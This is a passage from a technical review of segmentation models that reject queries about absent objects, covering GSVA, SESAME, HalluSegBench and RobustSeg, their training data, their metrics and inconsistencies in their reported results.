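In principle, a developer could read out the probabilities of the two tokens and compute

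P(absent) = P([REJ]) / (P([REJ]) + P([SEG]))

and then compare the result with whatever threshold suits the application. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that objects given a 20% chance of being absent are in fact absent about 20% of the time. Xia and colleagues did not calibrate them.

A model that is well calibrated on its training data can be poorly calibrated in use. Roughly a tenth of gRefCOCO's training queries have no target. Suppose a model trained on that mix gives the banana a 20% chance of being absent, which is odds of 1 to 4. If half of a user's real queries have no target, the prior odds of absence are 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 9, nine times as high. Multiplying the model's odds by nine gives 9 to 4, or a 69% chance that the banana is absent, but GSVA would still draw a mask.

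Some later systems make the threshold explicit. *3rd Place of MeViS-Audio Track of the 5th PVUW* (2026) describes VIRST-Audio, which segments objects in a video from a spoken description. It first estimates the probability that the object appears in the video. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the system skips segmentation and returns an empty result. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more queries and requires no retraining.

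### What GSVA's scores leave out

The main results for GSVA include N-acc but not T-acc, and T-acc can't be calculated from its gIoU, which counts each false rejection as zero and averages it with the IoU of the other queries. If 36% of the validation queries have no target, the fine-tuned 7B model averages about 0.69 on the queries that do. That average would fit a model that makes no false rejections and draws masks with an average IoU of 0.69, or one that falsely rejects 8% of those queries and averages 0.75 on the other 92%.

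Results on RefCOCO, where every query has a target, give some indirect evidence that GSVA does not often reject objects that are present. Before fine-tuning, the 13B GSVA built on Vicuna (an open language model) has a higher cIoU than the matching LISA on all eight splits of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, including 74.6% against 71.7% on RefCOCO's validation set. Frequent false rejections would have lowered these scores. This may not hold for other kinds of image. On radiology reports, *EliSeg* (2026) found that GSVA drew few false masks but also almost no correct ones.

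Ding and colleagues report both rates for several ways of having ReLA decide how many boxes to draw around the described objects. Keeping every box above a confidence threshold gave an N-acc of 32.0% and a T-acc of 99.98%. Using a yes-or-no classifier for the presence of a target gave an N-acc of 60.3% and a T-acc of 97.4%. Many users would accept a 2.6-point rise in false rejections for a 28-point rise in correct ones, but a screening clinic might not.

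### Small objects and mixed requests

Many of GSVA's remaining errors involve small or vague regions. For the query "the fridge furthest left top", no fridge is clearly visible in that corner, and GSVA marks a nearer one. Xia and colleagues suggest that a higher-resolution image encoder would help. The language model outputs [SEG] or [REJ] based on the 224-pixel copy of the image, where an object 50 pixels wide in SAM's 1,024-pixel copy is only about 11 pixels wide, less than the width of one patch.

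GSVA has a different problem when a single expression names both present and absent objects, because it gives each expression only one token. If a user lists "the green apple, the banana" with a comma, the model can segment the apple and reject the banana. If the user writes "the green apple and the banana" as one expression, the model has been trained to output a single mask covering whatever is present. It marks the apple without indicating that the banana is missing, so a robot that has to fetch both would return with only the apple and report success. N-acc can't detect this failure, because the query as a whole has a target.

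The order of a list may matter too. Xia and colleagues show 17 sample answers from the test sets, and the absent objects come last in all of them. If the training lists had the same order, the model could learn to reject later items more often and to reject everything after the first [REJ]. Their written template puts the absent objects first, so the order in training may well have varied. Shuffling the lists at test time would show whether the model relies on order.

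### Rejection tokens since GSVA

MLLMSeg, from Wang and colleagues, is the model that follows GSVA most closely. It keeps [REJ] and the multiple [SEG] tokens but replaces the 632-million-parameter SAM with a 34-million-parameter decoder. It also skips the mixed first stage and trains on the RefCOCO family and then on gRefCOCO. Its N-acc on the validation set is 71.1% with the language model InternVL2 and 73.2% with the newer InternVL2.5, against 62.4% for the fine-tuned 7B GSVA. All three use the same token, so the improvement must come from the rest of the system and its training, probably in large part from newer base models.

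*ContourVLA* uses a single no-target token to reject the whole query. Its language model writes some reasoning, then outputs either this token or the coordinates of a box for each object. Each box becomes a rough outline, which a second network adjusts to fit the object. N-acc on the validation set was 74.6% after supervised training and 83.2% after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from their scores. The latter score is 7 points above *AnchorSeg*.

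ContourVLA's results don't include T-acc, but in this case gIoU limits what it could be. The model's gIoU of 83.5% is almost the same as its N-acc, so its average score on queries with targets must also be about 84%, whatever the mix of queries. If it rejected 10% of the queries with targets, its masks for the rest would need an average IoU of 0.93. The same model averages about 0.82 on RefCOCO's validation set, so its high N-acc can't come from rejecting queries indiscriminately.

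Other systems express rejection in ordinary text or as a command. Hegde and colleagues, for example, use a "no_target" flag, and their best model correctly rejected 295 of 358 no-target queries (82.4%) and wrongly rejected 3 of 642 queries with targets (0.5%). *SAM 3* (2025) includes an agent in which a language model sends short phrases to the segmentation model and inspects the masks it returns. If no mask fits the user's request, the language model calls a tool named "report no mask".

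| Model | How it rejects | N-acc on gRefCOCO validation | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVA 7B, Xia and colleagues | [REJ] for each named object | 62.4% | not reported |
| MLLMSeg, Wang and colleagues | [REJ] for each named object | 73.2% | not reported |
| *ContourVLA* | one no-target token for the query | 83.2% | not reported |
| GenSeg-R1-G, Hegde and colleagues | "no_target" flag in the text | 82.4% (358 queries) | 0.5% (642 queries) |

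The survey *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026) places GSVA among models whose language part passes one or a few vectors to a separate segmenter. Some other designs have no separate signal for absence. In STAMP, the model in *Better, Stronger, Faster, and Broader*, the language model itself labels every patch of the image as foreground or background after a trigger token. STAMP therefore has to express absence through the mask, as LISA did, by labelling every patch as background. Its average score of 74.5 on the gRefCOCO test splits combines rejection with mask quality, so it doesn't show how well STAMP rejects queries for absent objects.

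For video, *SaSaSaSa2VA* (2026) moves the decision to reject a query out of the segmentation model. Two other models take the frames and the description as input, and the system returns an empty mask only if both classify the object as absent.

A built-in rejection mechanism can also do harm. *Bridging Semantics and Geometry* (2025) tested SegEarth-R1, a satellite-image model with such a mechanism, on the EarthReason dataset. Only 13.6% of its rejections were correct, so about six in seven were for objects that were present. It also failed to reject many scenes that did not contain the target. The replacement, Think2Seg-RS, has no dedicated rejection mechanism. Its language model reasons in writing about whether the target is present before giving SAM any location to segment, and reinforcement learning trains it with no reward for hallucinated masks.

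## SESAME, which says what is missing and corrects the query

GSVA's [REJ] token marks the blue apple as absent, but doesn't indicate whether the picture has no apples at all or just no blue ones. In 2023 Wu and colleagues proposed SESAME, short for "see, say, segment", a model that replies in a sentence instead. It first has to detect whether the object is present ("see"). If the object is absent, it has to tell the user and, where possible, suggest a query that does fit the image ("say"). It should draw a mask only for an object it has found ("segment"). In one example a user asks for a purple bus, and SESAME replies that the purple school bus isn't in the image but the yellow one is. When the image contains nothing similar, it should only say that the object is absent, as in "No bicycle is visible in this image."

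SESAME keeps LISA's architecture, in which the mask decoder runs only if the answer contains [SEG], and adds no special token for absence. Instead, Wu and colleagues changed the training data so that the model learns when to leave [SEG] out.

### How GPT-3.5 wrote the no-target queries

Training a model to correct queries requires pairs of wrong and right queries. Wu and colleagues made such pairs from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, and named the new datasets FP-RefCOCO, FP-RefCOCO+ and FP-RefCOCOg (FP stands for "false premise", their term for what a no-target query contains). For each image, they gave GPT-3.5 the true expressions and asked it to change one object, adjective or relation in each. For example, "a brown and black bird perching" became "a brown and black bear perching". The original expression serves as the correction, so if GPT-3.5 changes "the green apple" to "the blue apple",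 the model learns to reply that there is no blue apple but there is a green one.

FP-RefCOCOg has nearly as many no-target expressions (91,240) as true ones (95,010), whereas only about 12% of gRefCOCO's expressions have no target.

Wu and colleagues wanted to improve on R-RefCOCO, the dataset from *Towards Robust Referring Image Segmentation*, which makes negative sentences in five ways:

- take a sentence from another image;
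- use the name of a category that the image lacks;
- replace the target noun with such a category, so that "man in the left" becomes "cat in the left";
- change a colour or position, so that "man in blue hat" becomes "man in black hat";
- change or add a related object, as in "man standing left to the cat" for a picture with no cat.

Wu and colleagues call this naive random sampling and cite results such as a mug "in a green shirt". The criticism is a little unfair, because changing a colour produces the same kind of hard negative as their own method. The R-RefCOCO team also filtered the validation sentences twice with a trained model to keep the more challenging ones. But R-RefCOCO does not pair each negative sentence with a true one that the model could suggest instead.

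Experiments on R-RefCOCO had already shown that adding rejection can reduce segmentation accuracy. Adding a presence classifier to LAVT, an older segmentation model, raised the share of negative sentences with a completely empty mask from 58% to 82%, but lowered average IoU from 69.6% to 54.7%. RefSegformer, the model built for the benchmark, produced empty masks for 74% of negative sentences and had an average IoU of 68.8%.

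### How many of the "false" queries are true

GPT was given no images, only a list of the objects that annotators had described, about two per image in FP-RefCOCOg. Suppose a green apple and a red apple both lie on the left of a picture, and the annotators described only the green one. GPT can then change "the green apple on the left" to "the red apple on the left", which is true of the picture but labelled as false. Changing the position can cause the same error. One worked example in the prompt changes "the vase on the right" to "the vase in the back", though a vase can be both. The prompt does include a warning to be careful with words for position and size.

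Wu and colleagues mention only basic cleaning, to make sure that a program could read GPT's responses, and give no error rate. Their results allow a loose upper limit on the share of no-target queries that are mislabelled and do have a target. SESAME rejects 67.9% of the no-target queries and 3.4% of the true ones. If it also rejects 3.4% of the mislabelled queries, they make up at most about a third of the no-target set, because with a larger share SESAME couldn't have reached 67.9%. The real share is probably well below that. If it were a tenth, SESAME would be rejecting 75% of the queries that really have no target.

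The original expressions contain errors too. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024) found expressions in all three RefCOCO datasets that fit several objects, and others that were ambiguous or fit nothing in the image. Some of the corrections used to train SESAME must therefore be wrong.

More recent datasets add a check against the image. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) has a model write deceptive prompts with the image in view, then uses a separate prompt to check whether the described object or relationship is visible. The instructions for *RefBench-PRO* (2025) call for one subtle change to a real object, then a comparison with every object in the scene.

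Machine-written queries may also be recognizable from their wording alone. GPT's prompt includes "a kangaroo getting ready to cut a cake" as an example answer, and a system trained on such phrases could learn to reject whatever sounds odd without using the image. Testing SESAME on the text alone would show how much this matters.

### A cascade and a single model

Wu and colleagues built two systems. The first is a cascade that needs no further training. They give LLaVA 1.5 a long prompt containing a question about whether the object is in the image, a request for an explanation, and sample answers, including "Did you mean the red car in front of the man?" If the reply begins "No, there is no", the cascade shows the reply to the user and stops. Otherwise, it passes the phrase to LISA, which draws the mask.

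SESAME uses one model to say what is missing, correct the query and segment objects. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 and SAM's decoder together for 10 epochs, which took about a day on a single machine, using the same kinds of text and mask loss as LISA. They drew the training samples from the FP-RefCOCO sets, LLaVA's question-answering data and the R-RefCOCO sets in a ratio of 7:2:1. In the FP-RefCOCO part, they used nine queries with a target for every one without, to keep enough examples of segmentation.

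The R-RefCOCO data is included to stop the model from inventing corrections. Every no-target query in FP-RefCOCO comes with an alternative, so a model trained only on those learns to follow every denial with a suggestion. GPT also often made the FP-RefCOCO queries false by swapping "left" and "right", which a model can undo without looking at the image. When Wu and colleagues left R-RefCOCO out and asked for the left bookshelf in a picture without bookshelves, the model answered, "The left bookshelf isn't in the shot, but there is a right bookshelf." With R-RefCOCO included, it replied that there was no bookshelf. They add that the "say" scores were lower without this data, but give no figures.

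LISA hallucinates masks for a similar reason. In both cases, the model learned the form of the answer and applied it where it didn't fit.

### Results on FP-RefCOCOg

Wu and colleagues report recall on no-target and on true queries, which are the same as N-acc and T-acc.

| Model | N-acc | T-acc | "See" accuracy | "Say" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 0% | 100% | 51.25% | 0 |
| Cascade | 58.76% | 94.64% | 76.07% | 0.55 |
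| SESAME | 67.89% | 96.64% | 81.78% | 0.67 |

"See" accuracy is the share of all queries for which the model correctly judges whether the object is present. LISA's 51.25% looks like a coin toss, but LISA isn't guessing. The validation split has 9,554 queries, of which 4,896 are true, and 4,896/9,554 is 51.25%. A program that answered "present" every time, without opening the image, would get the same score. (For the other two systems, N-acc and T-acc imply an accuracy about a point higher than the one reported, and Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

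SESAME still draws a mask for almost a third of the no-target queries. On this nearly even mix of queries with and without a target, about a quarter of the masks it draws are hallucinated, while 95% of its rejections are correct. If most queries in ordinary use had a target, a smaller share of its rejections would be correct. The share would fall to 69% if one query in ten had no target.

Most of SESAME's errors are accepting queries it should reject, and the training mix may be one reason. Between 15% and 21% of the segmentation queries in training had no target, depending on how many true queries the R-RefCOCO part included, compared with 49% in the test. Wu and colleagues did not try other proportions.

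They did vary the proportion at test time and measured cIoU:

| Share of no-target queries | LISA | Cascade | SESAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.99 | 65.77 | 66.02 |
| 25% | 52.36 | 58.53 | 60.64 |
| 50% | 39.64 | 49.98 | 53.79 |
| 75% | 34.15 | 45.82 | 49.79 |

When every query has a target, LISA leads SESAME by two points, probably mostly because SESAME rejects some of those queries. The cascade uses LISA to draw its masks, so the 2.2 points it loses should be due almost entirely to the 5.4% of true queries it rejects. If SESAME loses as many points per rejected query, its 3.4% false rejection rate would lower its score by about 1.4 points. On RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, SESAME trails LISA by only 0.2 points. When a quarter of the queries have no target, SESAME leads LISA by more than eight points.

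The bottom row, labelled 75%, is odd. As the share of no-target queries rises from 0% to 50%, LISA's hallucinated masks add enough area to cut its score from 68 to 40. At 75%, they should have cut it to about 21, unless the masks in that test were much smaller. The scores of all three systems would fit a share slightly under 60%, so the row probably understates how much a 75% share lowers them.

### The evidence for forgetting

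The cascade's results are also the evidence for Wu and colleagues' claim that segmentation training made LISA forget how to report a missing object. LLaVA, which makes all the cascade's rejections, rejected 58.76% of the no-target queries without any training on FP-RefCOCO, while LISA rejected none.

Segmentation training is not the only difference between LLaVA and LISA in this comparison. LLaVA was asked directly whether the object was present and given a sample denial to copy, while LISA was asked to segment it. Wu and colleagues note that their long prompt worked much better on LLaVA than a plain "Please help me segment". The LLaVA versions may also differ, since *AnchorSeg* lists the original LISA separately from a later one built on LLaVA 1.5. Isolating the effect of forgetting would require asking LISA and the exact model it started from the same yes-or-no question.

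The wording of the task alone can produce a large gap. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B 150 questions about things that weren't in the image. When the model had to answer the question, it rejected 68 of them. When it only had to name what the question assumed and the image lacked, it caught 138. Its weights were the same both times, so a loss of ability can't explain the difference. LISA may well have lost some ability in training, but the 59-point gap is too large an estimate of that loss.

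LLaVA's ability was also limited from the start. Wu and colleagues built a second test from ReasonSeg, whose queries describe objects indirectly, and created no-target queries by pairing images with queries written for other images. The cascade rejected only 7% of these.

### What SESAME costs on harder queries

For this second test, Wu and colleagues trained a version of SESAME on reasoning queries as well. It rejected 86.5% of the no-target queries but also 10% of the queries whose target was present, three times its false-rejection rate on FP-RefCOCOg. They describe this as a slight decrease, but it would matter to a clinician asking about a lesion.

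Other groups found a larger drop in segmentation accuracy. On the ReasonSeg test set, where every query has a target, *Reasoning to Attend* reported a gIoU of 30.5% for SESAME and 47.3% for LISA. *AnchorSeg* later reported 34.9% for SESAME, so the figure depends on the set-up, but the gap to LISA is more than 12 points in both cases. Li and colleagues observed that SESAME withholds masks even when the object is visible.

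SESAME doesn't seem to be worse than LISA at finding the object. *Reasoning to Attend* compared the vector behind [SEG] with each patch of the image to map which parts matched it most closely. These maps overlapped the target about as well for SESAME (32.5%) as for LISA (32.1%). SESAME therefore appears to lose its masks at a later step. Unnecessary denials could account for some of the loss, though a less capable mask decoder would have the same effect.

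### Scoring a correction

SESAME's corrections are written in sentences, which can't be scored by counting as [REJ] tokens can, so Wu and colleagues used CLAIR, a method in which GPT-4 rates the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1. They compared each suggested correction with the true expressions for the original object and kept the highest score. SESAME averaged 0.67 on FP-RefCOCOg and 0.61 to 0.63 on the other two datasets.

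The abstract describes this result as feedback "judged helpful up to 67% of the time", but CLAIR measures similarity, not helpfulness. An average similarity of 0.67 could come from many partly matching suggestions, and no user rated any of them. A model also scores higher for undoing GPT's edit. If GPT changed "the green apple" to "the green pear", suggesting "the green apple" gets a full score, while suggesting a yellow pear in the same picture scores low, even if the user wanted a pear.

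Zhang, Zantout and colleagues (2025), in *IRef-VLA*, avoid the language model as judge. Their benchmark covers scanned 3D rooms, and a system has to state that the object was not found and suggest another. The score is the weighted share of the request that the suggestion satisfies:

score = (sum of the weights of the matching aspects) / (sum of all the weights)

The aspects are the object's class, its attributes and its relations to other things, with attributes weighted least. Suppose class and relation each have weight 2 and colour has weight 1. For "the blue apple on the table", the suggestion "the green apple on the table" scores 4/5 and "the blue cup on the table" scores 3/5. The weights are a guess about what people want, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that human ratings might measure quality better.

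A third approach scores the sentence and the mask together. Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, wrote 1,157 questions about images with the help of language models and human checkers. In 314 of them there is nothing to segment. A language model judges whether the answer is right, and the score is the geometric mean of that verdict and the mask score, each with a minimum of 0.1. For a question about an absent object this leaves four possible results:

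| Sentence | Mask | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right | none | 100 |
| right | hallucinated | 32 |
| wrong | none | 32 |
| wrong | hallucinated | 10 |

SESAME averages 30.0 on these questions and LISA 19.4. Because this score is combined, SESAME could have reached 30 either by drawing nothing and failing the judge nearly every time, or by getting everything right on 22% of the questions and everything wrong on the rest. The score also depends on the judge. Ishraq and colleagues scored their own system at 75.2 with a compressed copy of the judge, and it scored 72.1 with the full version.

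### A sentence or a token

An explanatory sentence is usually more useful to a person than a bare "No". *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026) describes a user who says there is a bag in the room and asks whether the model can see it. "No" might mean that there is no bag or that the bag is hidden, while "There is no bag in the scene" is unambiguous. If the user asks about "the tan lamp", the reply "The lamp is white, not tan" also shows which lamp the model is referring to.

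SESAME's feedback is less useful to a robot's control program. The program has to detect whether there is a mask, and the absence of [SEG] is as easy to detect as [REJ]. To use the suggested correction, the program would have to extract the new phrase and submit it as another query, and the robot might then fetch something nobody asked for.

Even when SESAME correctly rejects a query, the correction it offers is sometimes false, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Asked for the place where piano players should sit, it answered, "I can't confirm piano players should sit, but there's car players should sit." This answer counts as a success under both N-acc and cIoU because the model drew no mask.

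Later work on FP-RefCOCO has focused more on detecting absent objects than on wording the reply. READ, introduced in *Reasoning to Attend*, was trained on the same data and raised "see" accuracy on FP-RefCOCOg from 81.78% to 84.67% and cIoU from 53.79 to 56.12. It has no published "say" score. *UGround* (2025) shows sample replies, including one that says there is no "left guy in black" and points out a left guy in white.

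General vision-language models correct some kinds of mistakes more reliably than others. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested how often they correct a user who repeats a false claim over several turns. The average correction score was about 0.56 when the user had the object's identity wrong, 0.41 for a wrong attribute and 0.15 for a wrong location. The particular words substituted may explain part of the difference. When the location was wrong, the models often answered the user's main question without correcting the mistake. A segmentation model that did the same would mask the apple beside the plate when the user had asked for the apple on it.

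## HalluSegBench and RobustSeg, where the object is edited out of the image

A model trained on reworded queries, as SESAME was, could learn to reject any query that sounds odd without looking closely at the image. Editing the image and keeping the query the same prevents this. If "the blue bus" matches an object in the original image but not in the edited one, the model can't use the wording to decide whether to reject the query.

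*BEAF* (2024) applies this idea to questions about images. It compares a model's answers to the same question before and after an object is removed from the picture, and one of its measures gives credit only if both answers are correct. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes a collection of pictures with one object masked out, in which several vision-language models still report the object, apparently because it would fit the rest of the scene. The collection includes only pictures on which every model tested made this error, so it can't show how common such pictures are.

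Li and colleagues applied the idea to segmentation. In their task, counterfactual segmentation reasoning, a model must segment an object in the original image and abstain when the object has been replaced in an edited version. HalluSegBench is their benchmark for the task, and RobustSeg is a model they trained on similar pairs of original and edited images.

### A bus that becomes a taxi

Suppose a street photograph shows a blue bus. An image editor replaces the bus with a yellow taxi and leaves everything else as it was. The result is a counterfactual image, and the two pictures and two descriptions give four combinations:

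| Image | Query | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| original | "the blue bus" | mask on the bus |
| original | "the yellow taxi" (changed words) | no mask |
| edited | "the blue bus" (changed image) | no mask |
| edited | "the yellow taxi" | mask on the taxi |

Each query has a target in one picture and none in the other. A model that used only the query or only the picture would therefore judge the target's presence correctly in just two of the four query-picture pairs.

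HalluSegBench has 3,673 pairs covering 816 categories. An earlier version from the same group, PLAN Lab's *HalluSegBench* (2025), had 1,340 pairs in 281 classes. Some queries name the object directly and use RefCOCO images. Others, based on ReasonSeg, describe it indirectly, such as a question about where in the picture one could store wine.

To make a pair, a vision-language model proposes a replacement for the marked object. It is prompted to choose a common object of similar size and shape that appears nowhere else in the picture and doesn't fit the original description. GPT-4o is then told to edit the image, changing only the object's region. The original datasets supply the mask of the old object, and Grounded SAM, a tool that outlines objects from their names, supplies the mask of the new one.

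Li and colleagues reviewed all the edited examples by hand and discarded those with visible artefacts or wrong masks. This matters because image-editing models don't always follow instructions. The editing prompt includes a warning not to skip the change when the old and new objects look alike, which suggests that GPT-4o sometimes did. If a bus were left unedited but labelled as a taxi, a correct mask of the bus would be counted as a hallucination.

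### Delta IoU and the Confusion Mask Score

The first of the two main measures, delta IoU, is the drop in overlap when the words or the image change:

textual delta IoU = IoU(original, "blue bus") − IoU(original, "yellow taxi")

visual delta IoU = IoU(original, "blue bus") − IoU(edited, "blue bus")

Each term compares the model's mask with the vehicle that is actually in the picture. A model scores 1 if it covers the bus exactly and draws nothing once the bus is edited out, and 0 if it draws the same mask in both images.

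Delta IoU also rises when ordinary segmentation improves. Suppose one model segments the bus with an IoU of 0.9 and, when asked for the bus in the edited picture, marks the taxi with an IoU of 0.4. Its visual delta IoU is 0.5. Another model that segments the bus with an IoU of 0.5 but never marks the taxi also scores 0.5. A false rejection lowers the score too, because a model that draws nothing for the bus has an IoU of zero on the original picture.

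The second measure, the Confusion Mask Score, looks only at the hallucinated mask, so lower is better. It separates the pixels that fall on the look-alike, *C*, from those that fall elsewhere, *N*, and divides by the size of the look-alike, *M*:

score = (α × *C* + *N*) / (α × *M*)

The weight α makes mask pixels on the look-alike count more than those elsewhere. Suppose the look-alike covers 1,000 pixels, and the hallucinated mask has 600 pixels on it and 200 elsewhere. With α = 3, the weight Li and colleagues use, the score is (3 × 600 + 200)/(3 × 1,000), or about 0.67.

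An empty mask scores 0 and a mask that exactly covers the look-alike scores 1. The score has no upper limit because a mask can extend far beyond the object. A mask of 1,000 pixels that misses the look-alike scores 0.33, and a model that covers the look-alike exactly in a third of cases and abstains in the rest also averages 0.33. The average therefore depends on how often a model hallucinates, how large its masks are and where they fall, so it can't replace N-acc.

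### Results for changed words and changed images

Li and colleagues report these Confusion Mask Scores. PixelLM is another multimodal language model that draws masks, and "direct" and "indirect" describe the queries.

| Model | Direct, words changed | Direct, image changed | Indirect, words changed | Indirect, image changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| LISA 13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
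| PixelLM 7B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| PixelLM 13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| GLaMM 7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| SESAME 7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

On direct queries, the smaller LISA model scores 0.31 when the words change and 0.73 when the image changes, where a higher score is worse. Nearly every other model also does worse on changed images. A test that used only changed words would make LISA look much safer than it is. Increasing model size helps little. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowers LISA's score for changed images by 0.06 but slightly raises its score for changed words, and PixelLM's score for changed images barely changes with size.

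Small objects are the hardest. When the image changes, LISA 7B scores 0.99 on small objects and 0.60 on large ones, where higher is worse. Part of this gap comes from the formula, because the same number of stray pixels counts for more when the object is small.

It's less clear what the gap between changing the words and changing the image measures. A model receives one image and one query at a time, with no information about which was changed, and in both cases the query names a vehicle that isn't there. One difference is that "the blue bus" was the natural phrase for the original street, and the edited image still has the surroundings that go with a bus. Li and colleagues have this effect of context in mind.

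The edit itself may also contribute. GPT-4o has to fit the new object into the old one's outline, and a taxi in the outline of a bus may be easier to mistake for a bus than a real bus is for a taxi. The fourth combination could help separate these explanations. If a model can't find "the yellow taxi" in the edited picture, the edit has probably made the taxi hard to recognize. But neither measure uses the model's mask for that combination.

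### Whether written reasoning makes hallucination worse

Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner write out their reasoning before they locate an object. Each scores worse than LISA 7B in three of the table's four columns. Li and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning may strengthen textual bias, making the model rely more on the words and less on the image.

Research on other visual tasks gives this some support. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models hallucinated more and paid less attention to the image, giving it less weight in their internal calculations. Longer reasoning reduced that weight further. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found the same shift of attention from image to text, but also found that when the reasoning contained no hallucinations, the answer almost always contained none either.

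Alternatively, these models may never have learned to abstain. In *Seg-Zero*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained their model on 9,000 examples from RefCOCOg, where every phrase has a target. They rewarded well-formed answers and accurate boxes and points, but gave the model no way to answer "none". They also prompted it to compare the objects and "find the most closely matched one".

*VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same prompt and about 7,000 examples. Roughly a quarter came from gRefCOCO, which contains no-target queries, but the method takes the correct boxes and points from an object's mask, and a no-target query has no mask.

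Li and colleagues list both models as trained to suppress hallucinations, though neither model's paper describes such training. On FP-RefCOCOg, SESAME's test set, both models score 51.25% for judging whether the object is present, the same score a model would get by never rejecting a query. Li and colleagues themselves attribute this result to a lack of negative training examples.

A lack of negative examples can't fully explain the difference in scores, because LISA had none either and still scores better in most columns. The prompt may explain some of it. A model told to find the closest match will segment the look-alike, where the Confusion Mask Score counts every pixel three times.

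The output format may also matter. LISA's decoder can return a tiny or nearly blank mask even after the language model has written [SEG]. Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner instead pass a box and points to SAM 2, the successor to SAM, which usually segments whatever is at that location.

The clearest evidence about negative examples comes from a study of camouflaged animals. In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) trained a model to reason in writing and then either draw a box around a hidden animal or state that there was none. Half of the training pictures had the animal painted out. On three test sets of paired pictures, the model found the animal in the original and abstained on the edited version in 82% to 91% of pairs.

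The same model, trained only on pictures with animals, got 1.4% to 5.2% of pairs right, even though it could still abstain and still wrote out its reasoning. Before any of this training, the base model had abstained on 89% to 97% of the edited pictures, so training only on pictures with targets had removed its existing tendency to abstain.

One model from Hegde and colleagues, however, rejected 79% of no-target queries without any no-target examples added to its training data. It was trained on 7,099 examples from the VisionReasoner project but had a "no_target" flag, which VisionReasoner lacked. Their models also wrote coherent reasoning in more than 95% of outputs, so a model can write out its reasoning and still abstain.

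*CFCamo* may have reached a different result partly because it always used the same query, a request for any camouflaged object. A model trained only on pictures with animals could then get every answer right by always drawing a box. Varied queries at least force a model to compare the words with the picture.

Reasoning can help a model refuse. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) studied image-editing models that should decline impossible instructions. Replacing the reasoning in the training data's refusals with generic statements lowered correct refusals from 93.0% to 80.1%, though this result comes from a single training run.

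A model sometimes gives a location for an object even when its reasoning correctly identifies the object as absent. *RCoT-Seg* (2026), which segments objects in videos, gives an example in which the model was asked for a lion in a video without one. The model's training data had no examples without a target.

VisionReasoner's reasoning and final output also disagree on some queries that do have targets. Liu, Qu and colleagues had three experts check 200 of its answers. In the 26 with an IoU below 0.25, the reasoning described the image accurately 77% of the time but agreed with the final output only 46% of the time, so many of these errors arose after the model had described the image correctly.

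The evidence favours missing examples and the lack of a "none" option over reasoning as the cause. This would be fairly easy to test directly, because Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner both trained versions without written reasoning. If those versions did just as badly on HalluSegBench, reasoning would not be the cause.

### How RobustSeg trains on all four combinations

RobustSeg has the same general design as LISA and SESAME. Li and colleagues trained it by counterfactual fine-tuning, which adds up the losses for all four combinations:

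loss = *L*(original, "blue bus") + *L*(edited, "yellow taxi") + λ × [*L*(original, "yellow taxi") + *L*(edited, "blue bus")]

Each *L* combines a text loss with LISA's two mask losses. The correct output for the first two terms is the vehicle's mask. The two terms in brackets instead require an empty mask and an answer that there is no such object. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes hallucination, and the final model uses λ = 1.

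Using all four combinations helps keep a model from relying on traces of editing to decide when to abstain. In *CFCamo*, every picture without an animal had been altered with an image editor, and every picture with one was an original. A model could therefore learn to abstain whenever it detected traces of editing, and the test wouldn't reveal this because its pictures were made with the same editor. In RobustSeg's training, each edited picture appears once with a query it matches and once with a query it doesn't, so traces of editing don't predict the answer.

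The edited pairs are a small part of the training mixture, which combines RefCOCO, question-answering data, FP-RefCOCO, ReasonSeg and HalluSegBench in the ratio 12:2:3:12:2, though each HalluSegBench sample supplies four image-query combinations. Training excluded validation and test images and took less than six hours on eight graphics cards.

### What RobustSeg gains over SESAME

On direct queries, RobustSeg lowers SESAME's Confusion Mask Score by 46% when the words change (from 0.198 to 0.106), but by only 6% when the image changes (from 0.430 to 0.405). On indirect queries, the reductions are 49% and 18%. The abstract's claim that RobustSeg reduces hallucinations by 30% matches the average of these four figures. The smallest reduction is on changed images with direct queries, even though RobustSeg's training adds edited images.

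That 6% may not be a real improvement. Li and colleagues also trained versions with other values of λ. On changed images with direct queries, where a lower score is better, the versions scored 0.51 for λ = 0.8, 0.40 for λ = 1 and 0.46 for λ = 1.2, so SESAME's 0.43 is better than two of the three.

A breakdown by object size casts more doubt on it:

| Model, direct queries, image changed | Small | Medium | Large | Overall |
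|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESAME | 0.553 | 0.413 | 0.357 | 0.430 |
| RobustSeg | 0.542 | 0.463 | 0.369 | 0.405 |

RobustSeg is ahead only on small objects, by 0.012, so no mix of object sizes could give it an overall lead of 0.025. A mix of about 22% small, 55% medium and 23% large objects reproduces the overall scores of seven of the other eight models to within 0.003. With that mix, RobustSeg's overall score would be about 0.46, which is worse than SESAME's. At least one of the published RobustSeg figures must be wrong or come from a different version of the model or test set.

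RobustSeg's visual delta IoU on direct queries is 0.53, compared with 0.36 for SESAME. Since its Confusion Mask Score for changed images barely moved, most of this gain probably comes from better masks for objects that are present, including fewer false rejections.

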